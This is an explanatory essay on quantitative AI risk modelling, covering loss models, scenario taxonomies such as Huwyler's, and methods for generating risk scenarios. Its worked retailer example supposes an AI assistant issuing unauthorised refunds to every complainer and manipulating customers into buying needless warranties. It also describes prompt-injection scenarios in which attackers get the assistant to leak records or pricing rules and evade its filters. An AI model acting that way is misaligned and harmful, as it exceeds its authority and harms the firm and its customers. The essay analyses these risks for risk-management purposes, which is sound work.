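# Does quantitative AI risk modelling need a validated taxonomy of threat scenarios?

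## What are a loss model, a risk scenario and a threat taxonomy?

Quantitative AI risk modelling is the attempt to estimate how often AI systems will cause harmful events and how much those events will cost. Firms want these estimates so that they can set money aside, buy insurance or judge whether a safeguard is worth its price. Developers and regulators want them to help decide whether a model should be released at all. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, argued that robust work of this kind is "impossible without first establishing a valid, comprehensive taxonomy of risk scenarios". Whether Huwyler is right depends a good deal on what these terms mean, and risk analysts use several of them loosely.

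Suppose an online retailer uses an AI assistant to handle its customer service. The assistant is a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, and it can look up order records and issue refunds. The finance director asks how much the firm might lose through the assistant in the coming year. "Probably nothing, but there is a 1% chance of losing $2 million" is a more useful answer than "about $40,000". To give the more useful answer, the firm needs a loss model, which is a model that outputs a probability distribution of losses over a period, usually a year.

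### Risk as a set of triplets

The usual starting point is a definition from the first issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "what is the risk?" into three. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One answer to all three is a triplet, (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. Risk is then the whole set of such answers:

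R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

TU Delft's course book *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* still gives the definition in this form, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. For them, risk modelling means both laying out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm and estimating how likely and how bad each path is.

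A scenario is a described chain of events from a starting cause to a harm. Without an s, p and x have nothing to describe, so the triplet definition includes a list of scenarios. Part of Huwyler's claim is therefore true by definition for anyone who accepts the triplets. But the definition requires only a list, not a scheme for categorising the scenarios or a test of that scheme. A firm with decades of loss records might describe its losses without any list.

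### One scenario in numbers

Suppose the retailer starts with one scenario. A criminal hides instructions in a message to the assistant, and the assistant follows them and sends out other customers' records. Security specialists call this trick prompt injection. The figures that follow are illustrative.

Frequency is how often the event happens in a period. Say that it happens once in ten years on average and never twice in the same year, so that the chance in any one year is 10%. Severity is the size of the loss when the event does happen. Say that 60% of such leaks cost $100,000, 30% cost $500,000 and 10% cost $2 million. The average leak then costs $410,000, and multiplying by the frequency gives the expected loss, $41,000 a year. The year as a whole can turn out in four ways:

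| Loss in the year | Probability | Probability of losing at least this much |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 90% | 100% |
| $100,000 | 6% | 10% |
| $500,000 | 3% | 4% |
| $2,000,000 | 1% | 1% |

Kaplan and Garrick calculated the last column by adding the probabilities from the bottom row upwards. Plotted against the losses, the column forms a descending staircase, which they smoothed and called the risk curve. It is now usually called the loss exceedance curve. NIST, the US standards institute, gives an example in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), where an imaginary organisation has about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year.

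Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a firm has a stated probability of not exceeding. It can be found on the same curve by starting with the probability and reading off the loss. The retailer has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 96% chance of losing $100,000 or less, so its 95% VaR is $100,000. Its 99% VaR is $500,000. Huwyler's procedure ends with a reserve set at, for example, the 95% VaR. A retailer that set aside $100,000 on this basis would come up short in four years out of a hundred, and the VaR doesn't show by how much. Its 95% VaR would still be $100,000 if the worst leak cost $20 million. Another common measure, expected shortfall, takes the size of these losses into account. It is the average loss in the worst 5% of years, here $720,000.

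A second retailer faces only one danger, a 41% chance each year of a $100,000 fraud. Its expected loss of $41,000 and 95% VaR of $100,000 are the same as the first retailer's, but it can never lose $2 million. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability times consequence and held that the risk is the whole curve. Paté-Cornell (2025) points out in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that an average is no use to a decision maker who gives extra weight to the extremes.

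An expected loss can also mislead by suggesting an amount that no year will bring. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a companion guide on enterprise risk management, works through an attack on a health records system with ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays. It multiplies a 70% chance of an attack by a 30% chance that the attack succeeds, which gives a 21% chance of a successful attack. Multiplying that by damage of $1.3 million or $2.5 million gives an "exposure" of $273,000 to $525,000. On NIST's own figures, the loss in any year will be either zero or more than a million dollars.

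An analyst can calculate the loss from one scenario by hand. For twenty scenarios, each with uncertain frequency and severity, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes how each run draws one random value for every uncertain input and calculates the total, and how many runs together form a distribution from which the analyst can read exceedance probabilities, VaR and expected shortfall. The simulation combines only the scenarios that the analyst has included.

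### Categories, scenarios and the scenario set

A taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting threats or scenarios. Huwyler's taxonomy has nine domains, including Misuse, Privacy and Drift (the decay of a model's accuracy as the world changes), which contain 53 narrower threats. One of these, under Misuse, is prompt injection. The term names a technique but doesn't specify who uses it, on what, or with what result. Nobody can estimate the loss from prompt injection without those details, so the entry can't serve as a row in Kaplan and Garrick's list.

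NIST has the same complaint about the manager who says "I'm worried about floods". An analyst can do nothing with that. A hurricane whose storm surge floods the data centre, damages critical file servers and interrupts business is another matter. Goyal, Scott and Tucker (2025), in *A FAIR Taxonomy for Cyber Risk Scenarios*, a guide to the FAIR method of estimating cyber losses, offer a sentence to fill in: a threat impacts an asset via a method, causing an effect. Their example of a vague concern is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving access. It becomes several scenarios according to who attacks and what they reach. The same exercise with prompt injection might give the retailer these four, again with illustrative figures:

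| Scenario | Times a year | Average loss each time | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer talks the assistant into undeserved refunds | 6 | $2,000 | $12,000 |
| A criminal makes it send out other customers' records | 0.1 | $410,000 | $41,000 |
| A prankster makes it insult people and posts the screenshots | 0.5 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| A competitor extracts confidential pricing rules | 0.05 | $300,000 | $15,000 |

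All four belong to one category, and the cost of a single event differs between them by a factor of about two hundred.

The scenario set is the list of scenarios in a given loss model, in this case the four rows. A firm with an excellent taxonomy can still have a poor scenario set. If the retailer had thought only of refunds, its model would still have an entry for prompt injection, and would estimate the yearly cost at $12,000.

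Huwyler's phrase "taxonomy of risk scenarios" conflates categories with scenarios, although the procedure in the same paper separates them. The analyst first picks the relevant domains from the taxonomy and, in a separate step, turns "Misuse" into "External actor uses prompt injection via API" (an API is the channel through which other programs reach the model). Even that is closer to a category than to a scenario, because it includes no asset or effect and every row of the table could fall under it. NIST also separates the two. Its risk register, the table where an organisation records its risks, has a separate column for the category, and the organisation can use any taxonomy that helps to combine the entries.

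The line between category and scenario is not sharp. Kaplan and Garrick conceded that their own rows were really categories, since "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. Paté-Cornell recommends working with classes of scenarios, because more detail would produce too many scenarios to manage and might add nothing useful. A row is usable when somebody can give it a frequency and a range of losses.

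### Adding the losses up

The expected losses in the table come to $78,000 a year. This total is correct only if no event appears in two rows, a rule that Kaplan and Garrick state in a footnote. Two different events may still occur in the same year. Suppose the retailer's security team has its own entry for "leak of customer data", and someone adds it as a fifth row. If that entry includes leaks through the assistant, the model counts the same $41,000 twice. A taxonomy with overlapping categories can lead to this mistake, although the overlap is only a nuisance when sorting incidents. In Huwyler's taxonomy, the theft of customer records by prompt injection fits under Misuse, but it also fits "Personal Data Leakage" under Privacy and perhaps "Data Exfiltration" under IP Threat.

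The set must also have no important gaps. Minor gaps are acceptable because no list can hold everything that might happen. Kaplan and Garrick conceded this to their critics and proposed an extra row for "other" scenarios. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, asked for all the possible scenarios, "or at least all the important ones". Paté-Cornell wants a set as complete as knowledge of the problem allows. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, requires the set to cover a sufficiently large part of the risks, on the ground that modelling every scenario is neither possible nor necessary. Goyal and colleagues go further and call trying to model every scenario a mistake.

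How much a gap matters depends on which figure the firm needs. A scenario that costs $5 million once in a thousand years would add only $5,000 to the retailer's expected loss and barely change its 95% VaR, but it would more than double the largest loss in the leak scenario. A model that omits it may be complete enough for setting next year's budget but badly incomplete for deciding on insurance against disaster.

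Finally, each row has to be specific enough to estimate, but not so specific that no evidence applies to it. Goyal and colleagues find that "cyber threat actor" is often too imprecise and a single named hacking group is often too precise. They say the right level depends on the maturity of the firm's risk programme.

### Uncertain numbers and incomplete lists

The retailer in the earlier example might doubt its 10% figure for a leak of customer records and consider 2%, 8% and 20% equally plausible. The average would still be 10% and the expected loss still $41,000, but each value gives a different exceedance curve. The chance of a $2 million loss is 0.2% on the lowest curve and 2% on the highest, and the 95% VaR is zero, $100,000 or $500,000 depending on the curve. Doubt about the value of a number in the model is called parameter uncertainty. Kaplan and Garrick handled it by placing a probability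 distribution on the frequency itself, which produces a family of curves instead of one.

Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether the list leaves something out. For example, a faulty software update could make the assistant quote every price at a tenth of its value for a weekend. No attacker is involved, and none of the four rows covers it, so widening the range for each row will not add that loss to the retailer's results. Kaplan and Garrick describe a case in Los Angeles where some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked beforehand whether it was risky to reach in, he would have said of course not, and better estimates of the risks he already knew about, such as paper cuts, would not have helped him.

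The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, separates these two doubts in its 2017 guidance on reactor risk studies, and adds a third about which modelling approach is right. For parameters, it recommends that analysts carry probability distributions through the calculation. For omissions, it distinguishes gaps that analysts know about, such as a plant with no earthquake study, from gaps that nobody has recognised. Analysts can close a known gap by extending the model, or use a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the missing item does not matter. They can do neither for an unknown gap, which the NRC handles through safety margins and other means outside the model.

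A taxonomy helps with both doubts. It helps indirectly with parameters, by giving the people who count incidents agreed headings to count under. It helps more directly with gaps, because an analyst who sees a heading with no scenario under it may notice an omission that everyone had missed.

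## Who says a scenario list must come first, and why?

Huwyler, who directs programmes on compliance, risk management and AI at IE Business School and IE Law School in Madrid, claims that a taxonomy is a precondition for an estimate, not just useful to it. The argument concerns firms that must set reserves, buy insurance or defend a security budget but have no structured way to work out the figures.

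### What Huwyler finds missing

Huwyler blames a "Tower of Babel", in which engineers, boards and lawyers can't understand each other, for governance that reacts to trouble instead of anticipating it. An engineer reports an "adversarial perturbation", a small change to an input that makes a model err, while the board and the firm's lawyers want to hear about liability, regulatory breaches and damage to reputation. The EU's AI Act, NIST's framework for AI risk and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, offer little help because they call for risk assessment but leave the method largely to the organisation.

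Existing threat lists also don't translate threats into financial losses, and some cover only certain kinds of threat. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, focuses on malicious attacks and largely omits unintended failures such as drift. The OWASP Top 10 for large language model applications covers only language models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a broader list, but Huwyler finds it descriptive rather than operational. An engineer can look up "membership inference" in ATLAS and learn how an outsider finds out whether a model's training data included a particular person, but ATLAS doesn't explain how to estimate the probable loss from such an attack. That step is not obvious, because the loss may be only indirectly related to the technical fault. For example, when an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers, the firm's losses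 come mostly from fines and damage to its reputation.

The last complaint about frequencies is that public databases of software vulnerabilities, such as CVE, contain no counts of biased decisions or of hallucinations, the false statements that a language model presents as fact. (CVE lists flaws, not attacks, so it wouldn't supply a frequency for ordinary hacking either.) Huwyler concludes that frequency estimation is "difficult without a specialized taxonomy", which is much weaker than the "impossible" in the paper's introduction.

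### From nine domains to a reserve

To build the taxonomy, Huwyler reviewed 47 sources and merged their inconsistent schemes into nine domains. Huwyler included a threat only if it had been documented and appeared in a distinct way in operation. The published list has 53 entries. The last column of this table applies one entry from each domain to the retailer's assistant.

| Domain | Entries | Example | What it could mean for the retailer |
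|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 7 | Prompt injection | A customer talks the assistant into a refund |
| Poisoning | 8 | Targeted data poisoning | Someone plants false answers in the text it learns from |
| Privacy | 5 | Membership inference | An outsider learns whose records were in the training data |
| Adversarial | 8 | Query flooding | A flood of requests makes the assistant unusable |
| Biases | 5 | Proxy discrimination | Customers from certain postcodes, and so certain ethnic groups, get less help |
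| Unreliable Outputs | 5 | Factual hallucination | The assistant invents a returns policy |
| Drift | 5 | Upstream data changes | A change in the price feed leads to wrong quotes |
| Supply Chain | 5 | Compromised pre-trained model | The model that the retailer bought has a hidden flaw |
| IP Threat | 5 | Model extraction | A competitor copies the assistant by questioning it |

Each domain also maps to one or more of five kinds of loss. Three come from information security: confidentiality (secrets get out), integrity (data or results become wrong) and availability (the service stops). The other two are legal loss and reputational loss. Privacy, for example, maps mainly to confidentiality and legal loss, which includes fines under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The mapping gives engineers and lawyers common headings but doesn't supply amounts. For those, Huwyler refers the analyst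 to penalty schedules, models of the cost of investigating a breach and notifying its victims, and models of how many customers leave afterwards.

Huwyler describes the workflow as having six steps, though the paper lists five. The retailer would first examine its assistant's exposure, including who can send it messages and which records it can reach. It would then choose the relevant domains from the taxonomy and write concrete scenarios for them. Next, it would use experts and past records to estimate ranges for frequency and loss, and treat each safeguard as a reduction in one or the other. For instance, a filter that stops half of all attacks halves the frequency, and a $500 cap on refunds limits the loss. After running a Monte Carlo simulation, the retailer would set its reserve, for example at the 95% VaR, and document what it had done.

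The taxonomy mainly helps in choosing the domains. It also helps somewhat in choosing the shape of the distributions, since sudden attacks and slow drift need different shapes, as do capped and uncapped losses. But the frequencies and amounts are all set at calibration, which requires evidence, so a retailer with a perfect taxonomy and no evidence would still have no estimate.

A companion paper from the same month is more relaxed about completeness. Huwyler (2025), in *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend*, asks whether an AI project pays once its risks are in the accounts. For each scenario, the analyst works out the expected loss a year, which the paper calls the annual loss expectancy (ALE), for the existing process and again for the AI system, and then adds up the differences:

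Risk delta = Σ (ALE_current − ALE_AI), for all identified scenarios

Suppose the retailer's human agents used to cost it $50,000 a year in undeserved refunds and leaked records. The assistant's four scenarios come to $78,000, so the delta is −$28,000, which the firm should treat as a running cost of the project. The formula covers only "identified" scenarios, so any other scenario counts as zero. Huwyler also recommends a reserve of 10% to 15% of the AI operating budget for "unmodeled issues", new threats and unexpected declines in performance. That is sensible advice, and it implies that firms' lists will be incomplete. But the reserve depends on the size of the budget, regardless of how much the missing scenarios could cost. On a budget of $400,000 it would be $40,000 to $60,000, less than the cost of the smallest leak of customer records in the retailer's model.

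### Three claims in one sentence

The statement that robust risk assessment is impossible without a valid, comprehensive taxonomy of risk scenarios contains at least three claims:

- The event claim: a loss model needs a defined loss event.
- The scenario claim: a loss model needs causal scenarios, which lay out how a starting cause leads to a harm.
- The taxonomy claim: a loss model needs a comprehensive, validated taxonomy before anyone estimates anything.

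Each claim demands more than the one above it, and an argument for a modest claim does not prove a more demanding one.

Huwyler's point about frequencies is a good argument for the event claim. Suppose three employees of the retailer count last year's hallucinations. One counts every false statement in the logs and gets 3,000. Another counts only those that drew a complaint and gets 40. The third counts only those that led the retailer to pay compensation and gets 5. All three have counted correctly, but the highest count is 600 times the lowest, and the retailer can't interpret an average loss without knowing which count it belongs to. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as an event, but one sentence is enough, such as "an occasion on which we pay a customer because the assistant said something false". The retailer can use this definition without knowing why the assistant makes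 things up and without the other 52 entries in the taxonomy.

The complaint that threat lists aren't connected to financial losses supports a similarly limited conclusion. Every event in the model needs a loss attached to it, and a checklist of five kinds of loss may keep an analyst from forgetting one, such as a fine. The analyst can apply that checklist to one scenario at a time, whether or not the set of scenarios is complete. A shared glossary would lower the language barrier, and it can be accurate and useful even if it omits half the dangers.

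### Why causes matter

The scenario claim has its clearest defence in the work of Touzet and colleagues, who hold that estimation without scenarios "cannot yield a comprehensive risk picture". Elsewhere in the same paper they go further and call meaningful probabilistic analysis impossible without a coherent scenario. For them, a well-formed scenario names the initiating hazard and the conditions that must already hold. It then gives the intermediate events in causal order, shows where safeguards may succeed or fail, and ends with a specific harm. Their reason for wanting all this is mathematical. To find the probability that a whole chain occurs, an analyst has to know how likely each event is given the events before it. For two events the rule is:

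P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The retailer's leak scenario shows how much can depend on the last term. Suppose ten criminals a year try to extract customer records through the assistant. One filter checks incoming messages and another checks outgoing replies, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the filters fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both, which gives an average of one leak every ten years, the frequency in the retailer's model. But an attacker clever enough to disguise a request may also tell the assistant to disguise its answer. If half of the attacks that pass the first filter also pass the second, 5% get past both. The retailer then suffers a leak every two years, and its expected loss rises from $41,000 to $205,000 a year, although each filter still misses only 10% of attacks. An analyst who knows the two failure rates but not how the attack works cannot choose between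 these figures.

Paté-Cornell makes the same point about engineering. Backup systems protect a plant only to the extent that they fail independently, and a flood or an earthquake can disable them all at once. An attacker's attempts also depend on one another. Touzet and colleagues observe that a fraudster applies lessons from the first hundred failed attempts to the next one, so a model that treats the attempts as independent and identical will understate the chance of an eventual breach.

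This argument for causal scenarios is strong where events are rare or the system keeps changing, and both are true of most AI. It is weaker where a stable system has a long record of losses. A retailer with decades of recorded leaks could count them and ignore the filters, at least until it replaced a filter.

The argument also applies to each scenario separately, so the lack of a scenario about drift does not affect the quality of the leak calculation. Touzet and colleagues want scenario building to be comprehensive, and they criticise published work on AI for concentrating on single domains and leaving out parts of the chain from hazard to harm. But they describe modelling as a repeated process in which test results and incidents lead to revisions, and they recommend using scenarios to decide which paths to quantify first. They do not require a validated classification before modelling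 starts.

Paté-Cornell comes closer to the taxonomy claim by asking for "a complete set of known failure scenarios (or rather classes of scenarios)" to obtain a legitimate probability distribution of losses. The chance of losing at least $1 million in a year includes every route to such a loss, so each missing route makes the figure too low. Rare routes matter most here. According to Paté-Cornell, people have defended omitting a scenario after a disaster by saying it was too unlikely to consider. Leaving out a rare but grave event may be justified, but Paté-Cornell wants analysts at least to decide that openly.

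The word "known" limits the demand to what somebody already knows, and analysts can try to include that without first testing a classification. Paté-Cornell's own example of a cyber risk model, which analysts have used to study the risk of an attack on a space centre's internal network, sorts attacks under lost devices, data spillage, email, website, malware and "other". Those categories were enough to organise the work, and most of the detail is in the links between attackers' aims, their route through the network, the moment of detection and the resulting costs. SaferAI's modellers also began without a validated taxonomy. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains that they chose a domain, pruned its scenarios and asked cyber experts to review the selection.

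### What the EU Code requires

European regulators have adopted the order of work that these authors recommend, though not their preference for numbers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most capable models. The chapter covers systemic risks, which are dangers specific to those models that could have a large effect on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's press release of 10 July, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), describes the Code as a voluntary tool that 13 independent experts developed to help industry comply with the AI Act. The chapter's obligations would not apply to the retailer. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, according to their statement in the Future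 of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

A developer that signs the Code first lists possible risks under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must also consider a separate list of specified risks. For each systemic risk it identifies, it develops scenarios, whose number and level of detail need only be "appropriate". It must then build on these scenarios to model the risk, which in the European Commission's text means specifying the pathways by which the harm might come about. Finally, it estimates the probability and severity of the harm.

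The Code accepts quantitative, semi-quantitative and qualitative risk estimates. Developers may give a probability distribution, score a risk as "moderate" or "critical", place it in a matrix as "unlikely" with "high" impact, or use ranges of percentages and euros. They must take the estimate into account when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and they may release the model only if it is. But they normally define the limits of acceptable risk as measurable tiers of what the model can do, to which they may add risk estimates.

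The Code therefore supports the scenario claim and extends it to developers who describe their risks only in words. It gives the taxonomy claim little support. Its five headings are a taxonomy of sorts, but according to the text they overlap in some cases, and signatories use them without having to validate them. The European Commission relies on other measures to catch what the headings miss. Developers must run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, monitor the model after release, and learn from incidents and near misses. They must also allow a safety margin for the limits of their assessments.

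### The case for a taxonomy

A defender of the taxonomy claim can reply that Huwyler wrote "robust", and that an estimate from an improvised list is not robust. The paper does not define the word. If "robust" means based on a complete list, the claim is true by definition but gives the retailer no reason to want a robust estimate. If it means good enough for the decision at hand, only some decisions need a taxonomy, most likely those that involve more than one modeller.

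One of these is adding up losses across an organisation. Suppose the retailer's security team models "prompt injection", its lawyers model "privacy fines" and its data team models "customer data leaks". A single theft of records may appear on all three lists, however careful each team is. To prevent this, the teams need a rule, before they start, that assigns each loss to exactly one category. This is a good argument for putting the classification first, but it requires categories that don't overlap, and Huwyler's categories do overlap. It doesn't require the categories to cover everything, because the rule works even if all three teams have overlooked the same danger.

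Comparisons between firms provide a better argument. Suppose an insurer receives estimates from two retailers, one of $78,000 a year from four scenarios and the other of $150,000 from nine. The second firm may be in more danger, or it may just have thought of more scenarios, in which case an insurer that sets premiums by the total would charge it more for being thorough. The same problem would arise under the scheme that Touzet and colleagues sketch for advanced AI, in which regulators compare a developer's modelled risk with a threshold set in advance. A developer could get closer to passing by leaving out an awkward scenario. The independent auditors in the scheme would need something to compare the developer's list with, such as a list that someone else had fixed beforehand.

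Shared categories also let firms pool their experience, which is perhaps the most persuasive form of Huwyler's point about frequencies. A retailer that suffers a leak once in ten years will learn its own frequency very slowly. Two hundred similar retailers would together see about twenty leaks a year, but they can combine their counts only if they all count the same thing. They can't later apply a common definition to incidents that nobody recorded, so an industry that wants usable frequencies in five years has a reason to agree on its categories now. Agreeing on the categories doesn't make them valid, though. If every firm uses a list that omits the same scenarios, their estimates will be comparable but too low.

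Huwyler recommends the taxonomy to auditors for finding such holes, as a "definitive 'Audit Checklist' for completeness". People who forget a danger when they draw up a list will probably forget it again when they review the list, so an outside source is useful. All four of the retailer's scenarios involve somebody manipulating the assistant. An auditor could go through the 53 entries and ask the retailer for either a scenario or a reason to leave the entry out. The entry "Upstream Data Changes" might prompt someone to ask what happens if the price feed is wrong, and so uncover the weekend of mistaken prices that the model omits. The auditor could do this after the retailer had made a first estimate, which the retailer could then revise.

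A checklist can only prompt questions about what is on it, so calling one "definitive" overstates what it can do. Huwyler included only threats that somebody had already documented, which keeps out speculation but also anything that has yet to happen. None of the list's 53 entries describes an assistant that takes an unauthorised action with no attacker involved, such as refunding every customer who has ever complained. An analyst could probably file such an event under Unreliable Outputs afterwards, but nothing on the list would have prompted an auditor to ask about it beforehand.

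## How are AI risk scenarios generated?

A retailer needs other methods to think of events that Huwyler's list would not prompt. It can collect risks that other people have described, combine the elements that attacks share, examine each part of its own system, reason forwards from causes and backwards from harms, or ask a language model. Each method starts from different material and so misses different scenarios.

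### Collecting what others have described

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks that researchers copied from existing lists. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built it. Searches and expert suggestions produced 17,288 articles. The researchers screened 7,945 and stopped there because their machine-learning software indicated that they were unlikely to find more relevant ones. They read 91 in full and accepted 43. Later recommendations added another 31, and the resulting 74 frameworks contain 1,725 categories and subcategories of risk.

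The fourth and latest version of the MIT AI Risk Repository came out on 4 December 2025 and added nine frameworks and about 200 categories (*Repository Update*, 2025). The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 categories. Most of the material is expert opinion, but two of the nine new frameworks are based on incidents, one on 499 publicly reported AI incidents and the other on 135 involving chatbots. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, keeps a separate tracker of reported incidents.

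The team sorts the entries in two ways. The Causal Taxonomy records who or what causes the risk (a human, an AI system or "other"), whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy groups entries by type of hazard or harm, with 24 subdomains under seven headings: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system failures. About one entry in seven was too vague to place in the Causal Taxonomy or did not describe a risk.

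The causal scheme would immediately help the retailer find scenarios it had missed. Excluding "other", the scheme has eight cells (2 × 2 × 2), and all four of the retailer's scenarios fall under "human, intentional, after deployment". The retailer might add the assistant inventing a returns policy under "AI, unintentional, after deployment", and an employee loading last year's policy by mistake under "human, unintentional, before deployment".

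The retailer has to write those scenarios itself, because the repository holds categories, such as "privacy risks" or, more narrowly, "compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information". Anyone can download the entries, each with its supporting quotation and page number, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* The number of entries under a heading reflects how often a harm is mentioned in the frameworks, not how often it happens. Because the frameworks overlap, many entries describe the same danger.

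The method misses risks that no framework includes yet, and it under-represents risks that few people have noticed. Slattery and colleagues found that only 7% of frameworks included risks from interactions between AI systems. They also excluded documents that covered a single category of risk, so the database may omit dangers that appear only in specialist papers. Relying on a single framework misses even more. When the repository was first released, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework omitted about 30% of the risks found across all of them.

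### Combining attackers, targets and methods

A grid can produce scenarios that nobody has written down. SaferAI's modellers built one for cyberattacks in which criminals or states use AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the grid's three dimensions: the actor, the target and the vector (the type of attack).

The modellers took each list from an existing scheme where they could, so that others could repeat the exercise. For actors, they used a five-level scale of operational capacity, from hobbyists (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). For targets, they used American and British lists of critical infrastructure and grouped the entries into four types. For vectors, they started with seven kinds of attack from a study of real incidents. Most of these were single steps, such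 as phishing, so they worked with cybersecurity experts to define whole attacks.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the same group put the number of possible combinations at 560. They do not show the multiplication, but five levels of actor, 16 sectors and seven kinds of attack would give that figure. To reduce it they applied four rules:

- Historical prevalence: they favoured attacks with a long record, such as ransomware against companies.
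- Realism: they dropped combinations such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.
- Expected uplift: they kept a scenario only if they expected AI to make a real difference to the number of attacks, their chance of success or the victims within reach.
- Duplicates: they removed scenarios that closely resembled others.

Four cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds went through the list with them several times, and nine scenarios remained.

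| Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or data | Fraudulent messages that deceive staff |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or data | Buying stolen passwords, then stealing data and demanding payment |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or data | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
| OC3 | Organisations with money or data | Flooding a service with traffic until it stops |
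| OC3 | Small firms with money or data | Ransomware combined with data theft |
| OC3 | Large firms with money or data | Ransomware combined with data theft |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facility | Sabotage of industrial controls |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facility | Sabotage of industrial controls |
| OC5 | Targets of interest to states | Espionage with malware that keeps changing its form |

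The modellers included the two pairs of scenarios that differ only in the size of the victim to see whether AI lets attackers move up to larger and better defended targets. But six of the nine scenarios involve attacks on the same type of target, and none involves the fourth type, transport and emergency services.

SaferAI's modellers admit that their selection was biased towards historically common scenarios. Their rules would tend to filter out, for example, an AI agent attacking self-driving vehicles with an AI worm, a scenario in which the actor, target and method are all new. They thought the bias might be justifiable over the following 12 months, when novel scenarios would probably make up a small part of the risk. That defence is reasonable for a one-year forecast, but it means the list needs renewing every year. The bias also starts before the pruning, because the original list of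 attack types came from recorded incidents. Murray and colleagues concede that modellers would need a different approach for entirely new threats.

A grid also misses any scenario that falls outside its categories, and better pruning can't fix that. Suppose the retailer crosses its four kinds of attacker (customer, criminal, prankster and competitor) with four things it could lose (refund money, customer records, reputation and pricing rules). Its model covers four of the 16 combinations. The other twelve include a criminal gang that claims refunds in bulk, which is well worth adding. However, none of the 16 covers the weekend of mistaken prices, because every combination has an attacker and that weekend had none. Adding "nobody" to the list of attackers would solve the problem, but someone would have to think of doing so.

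### Starting from what the system can do

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to trace the sequences of events that could damage a reactor and to estimate how likely each one is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) reworks the method for general-purpose AI. The assessor starts by examining the system's capabilities (what it can do), domain knowledge (which subjects its knowledge covers) and affordances (what its connections, permissions and surroundings allow). A fourth category, impact domains, covers who or what is harmed, whether individuals, society or the biosphere.

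Each heading is divided using a five-level taxonomy that narrows from broad categories to individual hazards. The upper three levels are meant to be comprehensive. The lower two contain only examples, so the assessor has to add others that suit the system, drawing on incident databases, specialists or risk collections such as MIT's.

The assessor finds hazards by taking one aspect at a time, holding the rest constant and imagining that aspect at its highest plausible level. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. One aspect of the retailer's assistant is its permission to issue refunds. With that permission at its highest plausible level, the assistant can refund any amount to any customer without human approval. It could then pay everyone who has ever complained, the event that Huwyler's list would not have prompted.

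The assessor also looks separately for harms from incompetence, such as an assistant misreading the retailer's returns policy, and harms from competence, such as an assistant skilfully persuading customers to buy warranties they don't need. People who think of AI risk as a matter of errors tend to forget the second kind. The assessor also checks for aspects that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as access to order records and the ability to send email.

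Next, the assessor traces a pathway from each aspect to a harm, working in both directions, and scores its likelihood and severity. The scores are bands that each span roughly a factor of ten, because there is too little data on advanced AI to justify a precise figure. SaferAI's account of the framework gives the suggested formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

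Suppose the assistant can certainly issue unlimited refunds, there is a 10% chance each year that somebody exploits this, and half of such attempts would do serious damage. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 5% a year, which an assessor might put in a band from 1% to 10%. The formula suits misuse better than accidents, because its second term is the chance that somebody exploits the system, and an accident may not involve such a person.

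Of the methods here, this one is closest to Huwyler's in its order of work, because it starts with a taxonomy and then develops scenarios. But the taxonomy describes parts of a system and places where harm can occur, and its designers do not claim that the lower levels are complete. They also let categories overlap because they reason that real risks overlap. This is useful when searching for hazards, since an assessor who misses one under one heading may find it under another. Overlap becomes a problem only when the hazards are entered as rows in a loss model.

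Wisakanto and colleagues accept that covering more pathways means analysing each in less depth. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. SaferAI's modellers are less happy with the breadth and describe the choice of scenarios as potentially overwhelming.

### Starting from who controls what

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) also starts from the system, but it focuses on how the system is controlled. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it for complex systems in which accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. That makes it attractive for AI, where it is often hard to identify a broken part.

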